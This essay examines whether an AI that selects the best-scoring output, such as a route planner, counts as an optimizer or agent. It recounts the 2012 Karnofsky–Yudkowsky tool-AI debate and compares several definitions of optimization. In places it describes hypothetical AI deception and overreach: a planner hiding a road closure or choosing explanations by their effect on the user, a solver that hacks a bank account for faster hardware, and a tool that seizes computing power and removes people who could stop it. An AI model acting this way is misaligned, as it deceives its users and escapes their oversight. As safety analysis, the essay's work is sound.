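# Does choosing the best output by a criterion make an AI system an optimizer?

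## The 2012 proposal of a tool-mode AI and the reply to it

Many computer programs find an answer by comparing possible answers. A route planner such as Google Maps compares routes, a chess engine compares moves, and a search engine compares web pages. Each has a candidate set, which is the options the program can consider and return, and a criterion or score, which is the rule that gives every candidate a number. Selection means evaluating several candidates and returning one that scores well.

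Some people who study the safety of advanced AI think that a program that picks good answers from a very large set is already an optimizer, and that a powerful optimizer is dangerous even if it only gives advice. Others think the danger comes from a program taking actions, so one that displays its best answer and leaves the decision to a person is much safer to build. Both positions draw heavily on an exchange in May and June 2012 between Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute.

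### How the exchange came about

The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small nonprofit that worked on the danger from machines more intelligent than people. It hoped to avert this danger with "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for a system whose objectives agree with human values. Some people who followed both the institute and GiveWell asked Karnofsky whether to donate. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) published his opinion that donating to the institute was not a strong opportunity to do good, along with his plan to learn more. Karnofsky (2011) then interviewed institute staff about their work, and in May and June 2011 he debated the question by phone and email with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute and a programmer known for helping to build Skype.

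*Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. Karnofsky posted it on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. According to Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and conceded that the complaints were either correct or not yet answered by the institute in clear argumentative writing, and he put the complaint about tools in the second group.

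Karnofsky pressed that complaint partly for sociological reasons, as he recalled in 2016 in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, and he suspected that the experts had a strong counterargument they were not bothering to state. None of the supporters he spoke with could explain to his satisfaction why a future AI would be an agent, and friends of his in technical fields often found the idea of a tool intuitive. The distinction between tools and agents therefore seemed to him to be the missing counterargument.

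### The route planner and the two modes

The distinction is the second of his objections, which a LessWrong reader reposted as a separate thread, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky starts with Google Maps. As he understands it, the software considers multiple routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another, and a user who likes it can print it or send it to a friend. Karnofsky sees no reason here for the software to trick anybody. He puts Google Search, Siri, the chess engine Rybka and IBM's question-answering system Watson in the same class. Watson ran as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as well display its top candidate answers and their scores without speaking any of them.

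He then describes each mode in two steps. Let P be the parameter that the program scores by and D the data it already has. In both modes the first step is to calculate which action A would maximize P, given D. In tool mode the second step is to summarize the calculation for a person by stating what A is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score high. The person decides what to do. In agent mode the second step is to execute A.

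Suppose P is higher for shorter drives, and the program compares three routes with predicted times of 31, 34 and 42 minutes. In either mode, it calculates that the 31-minute route is best. In tool mode, it draws that route on a map, lists the other two and stops. The driver may still take the 34-minute route because it passes a bakery. In agent mode, the program steers the car onto the 31-minute route.

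Karnofsky argued that neither step of the tool version, nor the two together, is an instruction to maximize anything, so describing such a program as wanting something is a category error. The program may misinterpret a question, score the options badly and put the wrong one first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery in how it displays its results. He expected the same of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people, provided that its programmers ran it in tool mode. He thought such a system would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. Its users could look at its reasoning and test a proposed goal on paper before giving that goal to anything that acts.

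He distinguished his proposed tool from what the institute called "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions. In the discussions he had read, the oracle was either a hostile agent locked in a box or an agent carefully designed to have the goal of answering helpfully, whereas his tool had neither kind of goal.

Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a system may need more information to score its options well, and that gathering it is itself an action. He answered that a tool treats its data, D, as fixed, except perhaps for a few safe, predetermined queries. If more data would help, the tool outputs a suggestion to collect them, with reasons. He also thought it likely, though he was not highly confident, that intelligence by its nature involves considering and scoring actions before executing any. Programmers could then leave out the execution, if the steps can be separated that cleanly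 in a real system.

### The program of 2011

A year earlier, Karnofsky had written his idea as code. The emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published contain two versions of the code, and the difference between them is relevant to whether a tool optimizes.

The first version, from 13 May 2011, is a two-line program that takes a body of data and a hypothetical action, predicts the result of that action, and prints the prediction. The user supplies the action. The program doesn't compare actions, so it performs no selection. Tallinn replied that somebody could easily attach a "master program" with a measurable goal, which would repeatedly query the predictor and carry out the best answers. His example was a master program that looks for the best data packets to send over the internet to minimize the oxygen in the atmosphere.

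Five days later Karnofsky sent a fuller version, which he called the Google Maps AGI. It runs as follows.

1. The program reads the user's request and builds a utility function from it, that is, a rule that assigns a number to any outcome. Karnofsky imagined this part, `construct_utility_function`, as a human-quality ability to understand what a speaker wants.
2. It starts a loop over all possible actions and takes them one at a time. The list of actions does not change during the run, and neither do the data, which form a set larger than any human could process.
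3. For each action, `prediction_function` works out the outcome from the action and the data. Karnofsky pictured human-quality prediction on better hardware, and he considered this the only part that had to go beyond what people and computers could already do.
4. The utility function scores the predicted outcome.
5. If the score beats the highest score so far, the program stores the new score and the action that earned it.
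6. When the loop ends, `report` presents the leading action through an interface like that of Google Maps. It breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

In mathematical notation, with $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of actions, $U$ for the utility function and $f$ for the predictor, steps 2 to 5 compute

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} U\big(f(a, D)\big),$$

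and step 6 displays $a^*$. This is an explicit maximization, complete with a variable for the leading utility. It sits awkwardly beside Karnofsky's statement in 2012 that a tool has no driving utility function of any kind. The two fit together only if one reads him as speaking about the world. The program finds the largest number in a list of predicted scores, but it contains no instruction to make the world score highly, and it would finish its run in the same way if the user threw the report in the bin. Karnofsky and the institute's defenders therefore had no real dispute over whether maximization occurs. They disagreed about what follows from it.

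Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of the functions worried him, and Tallinn named the predictor. He later called it a rug under which all the potential issues were being swept, since a predictor good enough for an AGI would itself have to be an AGI. He also doubted that anyone could clearly separate out a class of systems without goals. An oracle might have the implicit goal of maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and almost every AI system has subroutines whose explicit job is to maximize something. He proposed a test in which designers of seemingly safe oracles ask the system a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP (a famous open problem about which computations are feasible), and then explain what prevents harmful side effects while it works on the answer. In their first telephone call, he had described his fear as a machine that converts the whole planet into computing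 hardware to finish a calculation.

Karnofsky answered that a person can estimate the consequences of an action without performing it. He saw the predictor as a formula that turns digital descriptions of an action and some data into a prediction, and computers constantly evaluate complicated formulas without interfering in the world. This correctly describes the code he wrote, but Tallinn was worried about the contents of a function that Karnofsky had named but not implemented. Neither man could settle that question in 2011, and they ended the correspondence agreeing that they differed over how probable the whole scenario was.

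### Yudkowsky's argument

In a 2008 blog post, "Dreams of Friendliness", Yudkowsky considered the suggestion that an AI might just answer questions and so not need goals. Karnofsky quoted his reply, which was that the AI needs goals in order to decide how to think. Yudkowsky argued that it has to act as a powerful optimization process to plan which knowledge to acquire, distill the information from its senses, pick answers out of all possible responses, and improve its own source code until it is a powerful intelligence. In his view, all of this is improbable relative to a random arrangement of the computer's memory, so the system has to hit a narrow target among the possibilities.

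Karnofsky found the passage vague and thought it overlooked the example of existing programs, which suggested to him that even "powerful optimization processes" could be run as tools. He thus accepted the word "optimization" and disputed only that the process must run as an agent.

The activities on Yudkowsky's list are also quite different from one another. The 2011 program is built to pick an answer out of a large space, and a route planner does the same on a small scale. But the 2011 program does not plan which knowledge to acquire or rewrite its own code, because its data stay fixed and no line of it alters the others. Even if the passage accurately describes answering, Yudkowsky gives no reason in it why a system that is very good at answering must also do the other things on the list.

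Yudkowsky (2012) gave his full answer in June 2012 in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, with contributions from Muehlhauser and the researcher Carl Shulman. He identified four components of the 2011 program that he called "magical", his term of art for parts whose workings nobody had yet explained: one that understands what the user wants, one that models the world and predicts consequences, one that plans, and one that explains the plan to the user.

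The planning component is the loop over all possible actions. No real planner runs such a loop on a large problem. Google Maps does not check every route, and standard search algorithms such as A* skip most of them. Some faster variants guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. On harder problems, even that guarantee is not achievable. Yudkowsky's example is the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can check what a sequence of moves does, but it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and 15 more to produce an algorithm that solves every position in 20 or fewer. People had to do original mathematics and computer science and write new programs to get there. He argued that a planner that outdoes humanity on such problems must also be able to do original research and write its own code. The answer it returns will depend on which answers its search can easily produce,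 as well as on the criterion.

The explaining component worried Yudkowsky at least as much. If a chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the user asks why, the honest answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify that the protein folds as the planner predicts. The obvious fix is to add understandability to the criterion. But then, instead of just displaying a result, the program models the user, predicts how well the user's beliefs will match the facts after each possible explanation, and selects an explanation on that basis. Yudkowsky thought the problems start here, and he borrowed a commenter's example of a planner whose accurate prognosis drives a patient to suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

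He concluded from these gaps that the instruction to just make suggestions and not do anything is "just more English" rather than a specification, and that a program that satisfied it might still do harm. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain. He accepted that a planner that never modifies itself might be possible, though he thought it unlikely, and he left open whether it would be the best design. But he insisted that deciding this required specialists, because an advisory system and an acting one would be far more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. Both need a predictive model of the world and some way to locate the user within it.

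He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. He argued that people notice the programs that advise them, but that other programs act without human approval. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders in microseconds.

In his reply, Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought a good deal about what exactly people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but had not made much progress on stating it precisely. Karnofsky's case for safety rests on that approval step, and the admission weakens both sides.

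### Objections in the comments

One commenter objected that Karnofsky had described a vast range of possible tools, and that Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube argument showed at most that a small subset of them would be dangerous. Google Maps is an existing tool that does no computer science research, and to refute the general claim, Yudkowsky would have had to show that it is secretly an agent. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that the subset was small. A third mentioned automated theorem provers, which have found some results that people had not, as a hint that strong tools need not behave like researchers.

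The objection is logically fair, since the reply gives no reason to fear a route planner just for being one. But it helps Karnofsky less than it seems to, because his claim was about an AGI in tool mode, and an AGI would belong to the subset of systems criticized in the reply. A comment under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* makes a more useful distinction. A system that researches at length, generates new ideas and writes programs for its own internal experiments seems both more effective and riskier than a chess program with a fixed search and a fixed board representation. On that view, the risk depends on what happens during the search, whether the system then works as a tool or as an agent.

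Karnofsky replied in the same thread with a test case. AIXI is a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined with exact equations. It weighs every computable hypothesis about its inputs and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky had said that AIXI as specified would kill its users and seize control of its own reward. Karnofsky proposed computing AIXI's best policy and printing it with a fixed procedure not driven by any utility function. People would then question the program about the policy's effects, adjust it until the policy looked safe, and carry out the policy by other means.

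Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not fill this role. Its criterion covers only its own sensory data, so nobody can direct it at a goal in the outside world, and its hypotheses may represent that world in forms no human would recognize. He also doubted that a fixed printing procedure could make an alien plan intelligible without any reasoning about what people understand. He thought this was conceivable, but hard at the least. Karnofsky replied that programmers had faced such difficulties before, since Google Maps also works differently from how its users think and still has an interface they can follow. Yudkowsky objected that a route planner is nowhere near as complex as a human brain, and that it would be hard to explain the recommendations of even the winning Netflix Prize entry, a blend of 107 algorithms for recommending films. The disagreement depends on whether a fixed display can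 convey a superhuman plan. If it can, the last step of the 2011 program is as harmless as Karnofsky thought. If the display has to choose its words by their predicted effect on the reader, the program contains a second maximization.

### What Karnofsky said later

In 2013 Karnofsky discussed the institute's strategy with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, and MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Yudkowsky was fairly relaxed about components that only learn facts. He was nervous about a system that mutates policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best, especially if the policies govern how the system modifies itself. Such a system also selects by a score, but it selects among ways of behaving. Yudkowsky considered most such methods basically fine at the level of power available in 2013, but said he would worry much more if the same algorithms ran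 on a computer the size of the moon.

By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about the importance of AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once guessed that experts had strong reasons for not being concerned, and had considered the tool-agent distinction a strong candidate for one of them. He gave up that guess as he got to know the AI field, watched the reception of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and heard reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

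The longer write-up for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organization he helped to found, discusses the distinction itself. He had seen no AI or machine learning researchers use an argument like his against Bostrom's book, so he now thought the distinction was less likely to be important at all. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions. With this method, an effective agent might be much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. Both reinforcement learning and deep learning, which trains large neural networks, also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its outputs. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he saw a greater risk than before that it would prove infeasible.

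These reasons do not affect the logic of the two steps. Karnofsky doubted whether anyone would build highly capable programs that calculate and report, and whether people could inspect them, but he still did not claim that such programs have a motive to deceive. The second doubt is more damaging, because a tool protects its user only as far as the user can judge its advice.

### Three separate questions

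Much of the dispute comes from running together three questions that can have different answers for the same system.

The first question is whether the system optimizes in some defined sense. The 2011 program does if "optimizer" means a program that goes through an explicit list of candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It may not under other definitions. Yudkowsky's 2008 passage used a different definition, based on how improbable the result is.

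A separate question is whether the system pursues an end in the world, meaning that its outputs work towards some state of affairs outside the program. Such a system would, for example, choose a different output if it predicted that the first would fail to bring that state about. A robot vacuum cleaner pursues a clean floor in this modest sense. Karnofsky's central claim was that a route planner pursues no end in this sense, however large a maximization it performs.

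A system can be dangerous without having an end of its own. In 2011 Karnofsky called his two-line predictor an enormously dangerous entity because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and he worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the program. Misuse and plain error are real hazards of tools, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about a narrower one, agent-like risk. This is harm that arises because a system's outputs work towards an end by means nobody asked for, such as deceiving people, gaining resources or resisting correction. A route planner that sends a driver to a closed bridge because its map is out of date has made an error. If it left the closure off the display because drivers who see such warnings tend to abandon the top-scoring route, that would be a case of agent-like risk, even though the planner is in tool mode and the driver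 controls the car.

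## What "optimizer" means: four definitions tested on simple cases

Whether a route planner is an optimizer depends on what the word means, and people who write about AI safety use it in at least four senses. In mathematics, an optimizer solves a particular kind of problem. Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimization by how improbable the result is. Evan Hubinger and his co-authors look at the steps inside a program, and Alex Flint looks at how a whole physical system responds to disturbance. The same program can be an optimizer in some of these senses and not in others.

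### Finding the best element of a set

In mathematics, an optimization problem consists of a set $A$ and a function $f$ that gives every element of the set a number. In the standard textbook form, which TeachBooks' *7.1. Formal definition* gives, solving a maximization problem means finding an element $x_0$ of $A$ such that

$$f(x_0) \ge f(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in A.$$

For a driver with three possible routes, $A$ contains the routes, $f$ is the negative of the driving time, and $x_0$ is the fastest route, which takes 31 minutes. Computer scientists also accept programs that come close to the best element. Otherwise, few real route planners would qualify.

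The function can represent anything, including the height of a curve on graph paper. The program may check every element, skip most of them or use algebra. The definition also doesn't depend on what anybody does with $x_0$ afterwards. A pocket calculator that finds the lowest point of a parabola therefore qualifies, so knowing that a program is an optimizer in this sense tells us almost nothing about its risks.

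### Optimization power and its baseline

Yudkowsky wanted to measure how strongly a mind, or any process that resembles one, steers events. He described his measure in *Optimization* (2008) and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a space of possible outcomes, a weight for each outcome, and an order of preference among them. One adds up the weights of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached, divides by the total weight, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

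$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P\big(\{y : y \succeq x\}\big),$$

where $P$ is the share of the total weight and $y \succeq x$ means that $y$ ranks at least as high as $x$.

Suppose a program generates 1,024 outputs, weights them equally, and returns the best one. Only one output ranks at least as high as the one returned, so the share is 1/1,024. Since 1,024 is $2^{10}$, the program has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. Returning the second-best output would count as 9 bits, because two outputs rank at least that high. If 32 outputs tied for first place, returning one of them would count as only 5 bits. Returning the single best of $n$ equally weighted outputs counts as $\log_2 n$ bits, so each doubling of the number of candidates adds one bit, and 20 bits correspond to a share of about one in a million.

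The measure leaves out effort. A program that tries all 1,024 outputs scores the same 10 bits as one that finds the best output directly. A commenter under *Optimization* pointed out that exhaustive search usually ranks as the best algorithm on this measure. In the post itself, Yudkowsky had suggested measuring intelligence by dividing the bits by the resources used.

A harder problem is choosing the baseline, meaning the probabilities that the outcomes would have had without the program. The same output with the same score can count as 10, 2 or 20 bits, depending on the baseline. The figure of 10 bits assumes that each of the 1,024 outputs was equally likely. If a person working alone would have produced the best output one time in four, the program has contributed 2 bits. If the 1,024 outputs are the top entries from an earlier pool of 1,048,576 drafts, the winner is one in $2^{20}$ of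 the whole pool and counts as 20 bits.

Yudkowsky knew that the figure changes in this way. In his account, it measures how surprising the outcome would be to someone who believed no optimization process was present. He added that people tend to measure from their own level of ability, so a solution that looks obvious to them seems to need no optimization, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thought this explained why people say AI has made no progress.

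*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) builds the baseline into the formula as a default probability distribution, which can represent beliefs about what happens if nobody acts. A commenter replied that finding the right default is "the entire problem". A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so when the same person gets the same taco, it counts as more bits of optimization in the desert. The post also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking doesn't show. One of its formulas failed because adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with zero probability could make the measured power arbitrarily low.

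Recent work makes the choice of baseline more explicit but still requires one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats optimizing power as an adjustable parameter that shifts probability towards higher-valued states. In an example with four states, a setting of 0 leaves the initial probabilities unchanged, a setting of 1 makes the two best states more likely, and a setting of 10 makes only the best state more likely. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) measures how much a system raises the probability of futures that are unlikely under a "passive baseline" but still valid under the rules of the domain. Someone has to supply the initial probabilities for the first measure, and the passive baseline and the rules of validity for the second.

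The choice of outcome space matters just as much to the question of tools and agents. Yudkowsky was interested in outcomes in the world. If a program applies ten bits of selection to a list of routes and the driver throws the printout away, the traffic is unchanged, so the program has exerted no optimization power over it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses a measure called empowerment that captures this difference between selecting outputs and affecting the world. Empowerment measures how many distinct states a system can reliably steer its surroundings into. A system that can choose freely among $N$ equally likely states has $\log_2 N$ bits of empowerment, and a system whose actions change nothing has zero. A program can therefore do a lot of selection with no empowerment, although empowerment measures only what a system could do and also depends on how finely one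 divides up the states.

### Searching inside the system

Measuring optimization from outside a system can also pick out the wrong things. Daniel Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) considers the idea that a system optimizes an objective if the objective is met much better than it would be if the system were absent or behaved randomly. A bottle cap would then count as an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle far more reliably than no cap would. Filan argued that a cap is just a rigid object and that the optimizer was whoever designed it. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky could answer this objection. Yudkowsky held that one should call something an optimizer only if no simpler description does as well, and "a rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler.

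Filan's liver is a better counterexample because it is hard to describe. His bank balance is much higher than it would be if his liver were absent or behaved randomly, because he could not live or earn money without a working liver, but nobody would conclude that his liver optimizes his bank balance. His *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives the opposite kind of counterexample, real optimizers that fail the same test. A route planner with an identical backup would be such a case. The main planner compares routes and picks the fastest, but removing it makes no difference to the route.

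Filan wanted a definition that somebody could apply by reading an algorithm, without running it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) comes close. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A planning algorithm qualifies, and so does Karnofsky's 2011 program. An image classifier usually does not, although a training algorithm optimized it. A bottle cap was also optimized, by a person, but does no optimizing itself.

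In a 2021 episode of AXRP, Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger used an example to explain why he prefers looking inside a system. Suppose a program learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. Its behavior in those mazes cannot show whether it learned to look for exits or for green arrows, because the difference appears only when the arrow is somewhere else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the related point that successful behavior becomes a weaker signal of alignment as current systems become more capable.

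But people can misread a system's internals. Filan asked Hubinger about a maze program with a variable called `my_utility`, which holds a path's length, and a function called `my_maximizer`, which a careless programmer wrote to find the minimum. Hubinger said the program's real objective is the opposite of what the names suggest, because it finds short paths. A person can check this by reading a few lines of code, whereas a large neural network has no named variables to read. Hubinger said in 2021 that he had no idea how often trained networks contain this kind of search, though he guessed that most did not.

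Hubinger and colleagues also admitted a gap in their definition. They were ultimately worried about a system that pushes toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assumed that internal search gives a system enough structure to do this, but wrote in a footnote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system without referring to preferences or internal search. It is a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target states from any starting point in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so even when disturbed on the way. A ball in a valley meets this definition because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and returns there after a push. Billiard balls don't meet it, since moving one in mid-shot changes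 where all of them come to rest.

Flint's first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce $(x^2-2)^2$, which is zero when $x$ is the square root of two. If somebody changes the guess to 1.7 while the program is running, the next step starts to move it back toward the square root of two. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash after such interference.

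The same test gives a different result for the 2011 program. Its loop stores the best action so far and moves on. If somebody replaces the stored action with a poor one after the loop has passed the best action, the program will never evaluate the best action again and will return the best of whatever remained on the list. So the program maximizes by going through its candidates once, and it has no tendency to recover from the change.

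Flint considers the whole system, including whatever is being acted on. A building crew, its materials and the site form an optimizing system, because if someone knocks down a wall overnight, the crew rebuilds it the next day. In his view, asking whether a liver is the optimizer makes as little sense as asking whether the planet or the star is "doing" the orbiting. He also treats optimization as a matter of degree. For example, a barrier might stop a ball rolling down into a valley on its own, but the ball can get past it with the help of a robot whose goal is to move it to the bottom.

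Flint also excludes some AI systems from the definition. For example, a neural network that identifies faces by passing an image through its layers once is intelligent software but not an optimizing system.

### Selection and control

Yudkowsky's single measure covers two activities that Abram Demski separated in *Selection vs Control* (2019). His main example of selection is simulated annealing, a search method that builds a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is, tries another, and eventually outputs one. The algorithm can try any candidate without making another better or worse, and only the final output matters.

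His main example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It has sensors and can adjust its course, but it flies only one path. It can't try a turn, see whether the turn leads to a miss and then go back. Every adjustment affects both the outcome and which adjustments are possible later. The full result becomes clear only when it's too late to change it.

This difference explains much of the trouble with baselines. In selection, the candidates and the criterion are given, so one can compare the output with a randomly chosen candidate. Demski calls this situation "fairly objective", but somebody still has to decide which set of candidates to count, as the calculation with 2, 10 and 20 bits shows. In control, there is no list of candidates, so one has to imagine the other paths the missile might have taken and what it would have done without guidance.

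A chess program combines the two, controlling the course of a game by selecting among moves before each turn. Demski points out that one should judge its search by how well it picks high-value options within its model of the game, but its play by how well it does against a real opponent. Similarly, one can judge a route planner by whether it finds the fastest route on the map or by whether it gets the driver home quickly.

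Demski tried several ways to sharpen the boundary between selection and control and found exceptions to each. Good feedback can't be the test, since many searches use rough estimates of quality, and a thermostat that knew the exact temperature would still be a controller. Control also can't be defined as earlier choices changing later options. A gambler playing slot machines with fixed odds has the same options at every turn, yet every pull costs or wins real money. Demski's preferred test was whether one cares only about the end result or about every outcome along the way, but evolution by natural selection looks like a selection process and doesn't fit that test.

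He concluded that the distinction may be between "different types of analysis" rather than types of object, though he was still somewhat confused about it. This matters for tools that give repeated advice. Someone who examines one run of a search engine sees a finished selection from a list, while someone who examines a year of its results sees a series of outputs, each of which may affect what people do next. Both descriptions can be true of the same software, so calling it a tool that only selects doesn't settle what it does over time.

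### The definitions applied to seven cases

The table uses the strict reading of each definition. The figures in bits are simple illustrations, and each assumes the baseline stated in its cell.

| Case | Finds the best element of a set | Optimization power | Internal search | Optimizing system in Flint's sense | Selection or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting function | Yes, it returns the order with no pair out of place | About 21.8 bits for ten different numbers, against a random order | No, it never scores whole orderings | Not in the world; some methods recover from swaps in memory | Selection |
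| One-pass filter | No, it returns everything above a bar | At least 3 bits if one item in eight passes | Borderline, with an explicit test but no search for better items | No | Selection in a weak form |
| Route planner | Yes, at least approximately | About 1.6 bits for the best of three routes | Yes | Not on its own | Selection |
| Chess engine | Yes, for the move with the best estimate | 5 bits for the best of 32 moves | Yes | Yes if it plays the game, no if it only displays a move | Selection inside control |
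| Ranked list of web pages | Yes | 10 bits for the best of 1,024 pages | Yes | Mostly no | Selection |
| Thermostat | No | 4 bits if the unheated room would be warm enough one hour in 16 | No | Yes, together with the room and heater | Control |
| Bottle cap | No | Positive against an open bottle, but a simpler description exists | No | No | Neither |

The ranked list is an optimizer in the mathematical sense and in Hubinger's, because the software scores the pages and puts the highest first. But if somebody rewrites a web page so that it no longer answers the question, the list does nothing to restore the page. The thermostat gets the opposite results. It stores a target temperature but doesn't search for anything or compare candidates, yet the room returns to that temperature on a cold morning or after somebody opens a window. Someone told only that both are "optimizers" will probably expect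 the ranked list to behave like the thermostat.

A bottle cap fails Flint's test for a related reason. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the system doesn't move from a larger set of states into a smaller one, and a water molecule that gets out doesn't come back.

The sorting function has the most bits of any program in the table and is the least worrying. Ten different numbers can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways, and the function returns the only correct one every time. Bits measure how narrow a target is, and an extremely narrow target can have no connection to people or the world.

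In the table, switching a chess engine from tool mode to agent mode changes only whether the engine is part of an optimizing system in Flint's sense. The switch would also change the optimization power if the outcomes were final positions of the game instead of individual moves. This explains how Karnofsky and Yudkowsky could disagree about how much the mode matters for the same program.

### "It selects, so it optimizes, so it is like an agent"

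A common argument that search engines resemble agents is flawed because it uses "optimize" in two senses. The argument is that a search engine optimizes because it selects the best-scoring pages, and that optimizers push the world towards their goals, as agents do. Selecting the best page makes the engine an optimizer in the mathematical sense, but pushing the world towards a goal requires something closer to Flint's sense.

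Joar Skalse, one of Hubinger's co-authors, made this objection in *Two senses of “optimizer”* (2019). He distinguishes a system that solves a computational optimization problem from one that optimizes its environment. If somebody connects a program that finds the best value under linear constraints to a simulated world, there is normally no reason for its answers to push that world in any particular direction. But a simple learning agent that looks up the value of each action in a table can push its environment steadily in one direction without running any optimization algorithm internally.

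Skalse finds this shift between the two senses in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a tool AI that manages its own search intelligently. While looking for a good way to search, it might come up with a plan that begins by acquiring more computing power and removing people who could interrupt it. Skalse agrees that a powerful tool would optimize its own computation, but he sees no explanation of why this would make it act on its surroundings. He thinks parts of Yudkowsky's "Dreams of Friendliness" make the same shift.

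Several comments under his post try to supply the missing step. One commenter argued that every computation is a physical process, so a program that solves an equation always changes its environment, and the only question is how much. Skalse had anticipated this by comparing two hypothetical computers. One solves problems very quickly, while the other solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. Both affect the world, but only the second brings about a particular state of it. Another commenter added that heat and electrical noise from a running computer change the environment but don't steer it.

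A stronger reply concerns programs that choose how to compute. Suppose a program searches for whichever other program will deliver the answer soonest, judged by the time it would really take. The best-scoring option might be a program that sends radio signals from the computer's circuits to a nearby router, hacks a bank account and orders faster hardware. The original criterion was about an equation, but measuring real time makes the score depend on the outside world. The commenter who proposed the scenario accepted that using a fixed formula to estimate the number of steps would close this particular route. So selecting by a criterion can lead to acting on the world, but whether it does depends on what the score measures.

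Another exchange describes something very close to Karnofsky's tool. One commenter imagined encoding how the world works as a logic problem and asking a very powerful solver for actions that achieve some goal. The solver would then look like a system that optimizes its environment. A second commenter asked what to call the solver if it finds the plans but doesn't carry them out. The first was unsure but leaned towards calling it a solver of problems. A sorting function would get the same label, but the solver's answers would be plans for changing the world, which are a much more serious matter than a sorted list.

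The meaning of "agent" can shift too. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that the word has no widely accepted definition and uses a loose set of properties, including pursuing a goal without precise instructions, affecting the world with little human mediation, and acting as if in pursuit of an objective. A route planner has the first property to some degree and, in tool mode, very little of the second. The third is easy to satisfy because of the words "as if". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one can describe practically any system that produces outputs as if it had a goal, even a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. It concludes that whether such a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point.

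Attempts to measure goal-directedness run into the same difficulty. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares an agent's performance on a task with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means the agent did no better than chance. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can build a poor tower and still score 1 if it built the best tower its abilities allowed. The score is useful for judging whether a model uses the abilities it has, but a route planner that always returned the best route it could find would also score 1, whether or not it was in tool mode.

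*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls a chess program goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. But it claims that a system must also have intelligence and the ability to affect the world to pose the dangers the paper describes. So classifying a chess engine in tool mode as goal-directed is not enough to show that it is dangerous.

### The case for the broad usage

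Heavy selection by a system still deserves attention, for a reason Hubinger gave on AXRP. Once a model searches a large space and picks what satisfies some criterion, he said, the criterion "has become an objective of sorts", because so much selection goes into producing the output. People should therefore want the criterion to be one they like. This argument does not depend on calling the system an optimizer or an agent.

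When a program returns the better of two drafts, the criterion contributes 1 bit of selection, and the result still mostly resembles what the drafting process normally produces. Returning the best of a million drafts raises this to about 20 bits, and the winner may be something the drafting process would almost never have produced alone. Any feature that the criterion rewards by mistake then has a good chance of appearing in the result. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal version of this concern, in which a capable enough agent does worse by maximizing a flawed score than by using no information about the goal.

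Hubinger's point is a reason to check the score used by any strong selector, including one that only displays its answers, but it doesn't show that such a selector works towards a goal outside itself. If a planner compares a million routes by driving time alone, it may send its users down a narrow street beside a school to save 20 seconds. A programmer can fix this fault in the score by adding a penalty for such streets, and the planner will then rank the routes by the new score without any tendency to get around the change.

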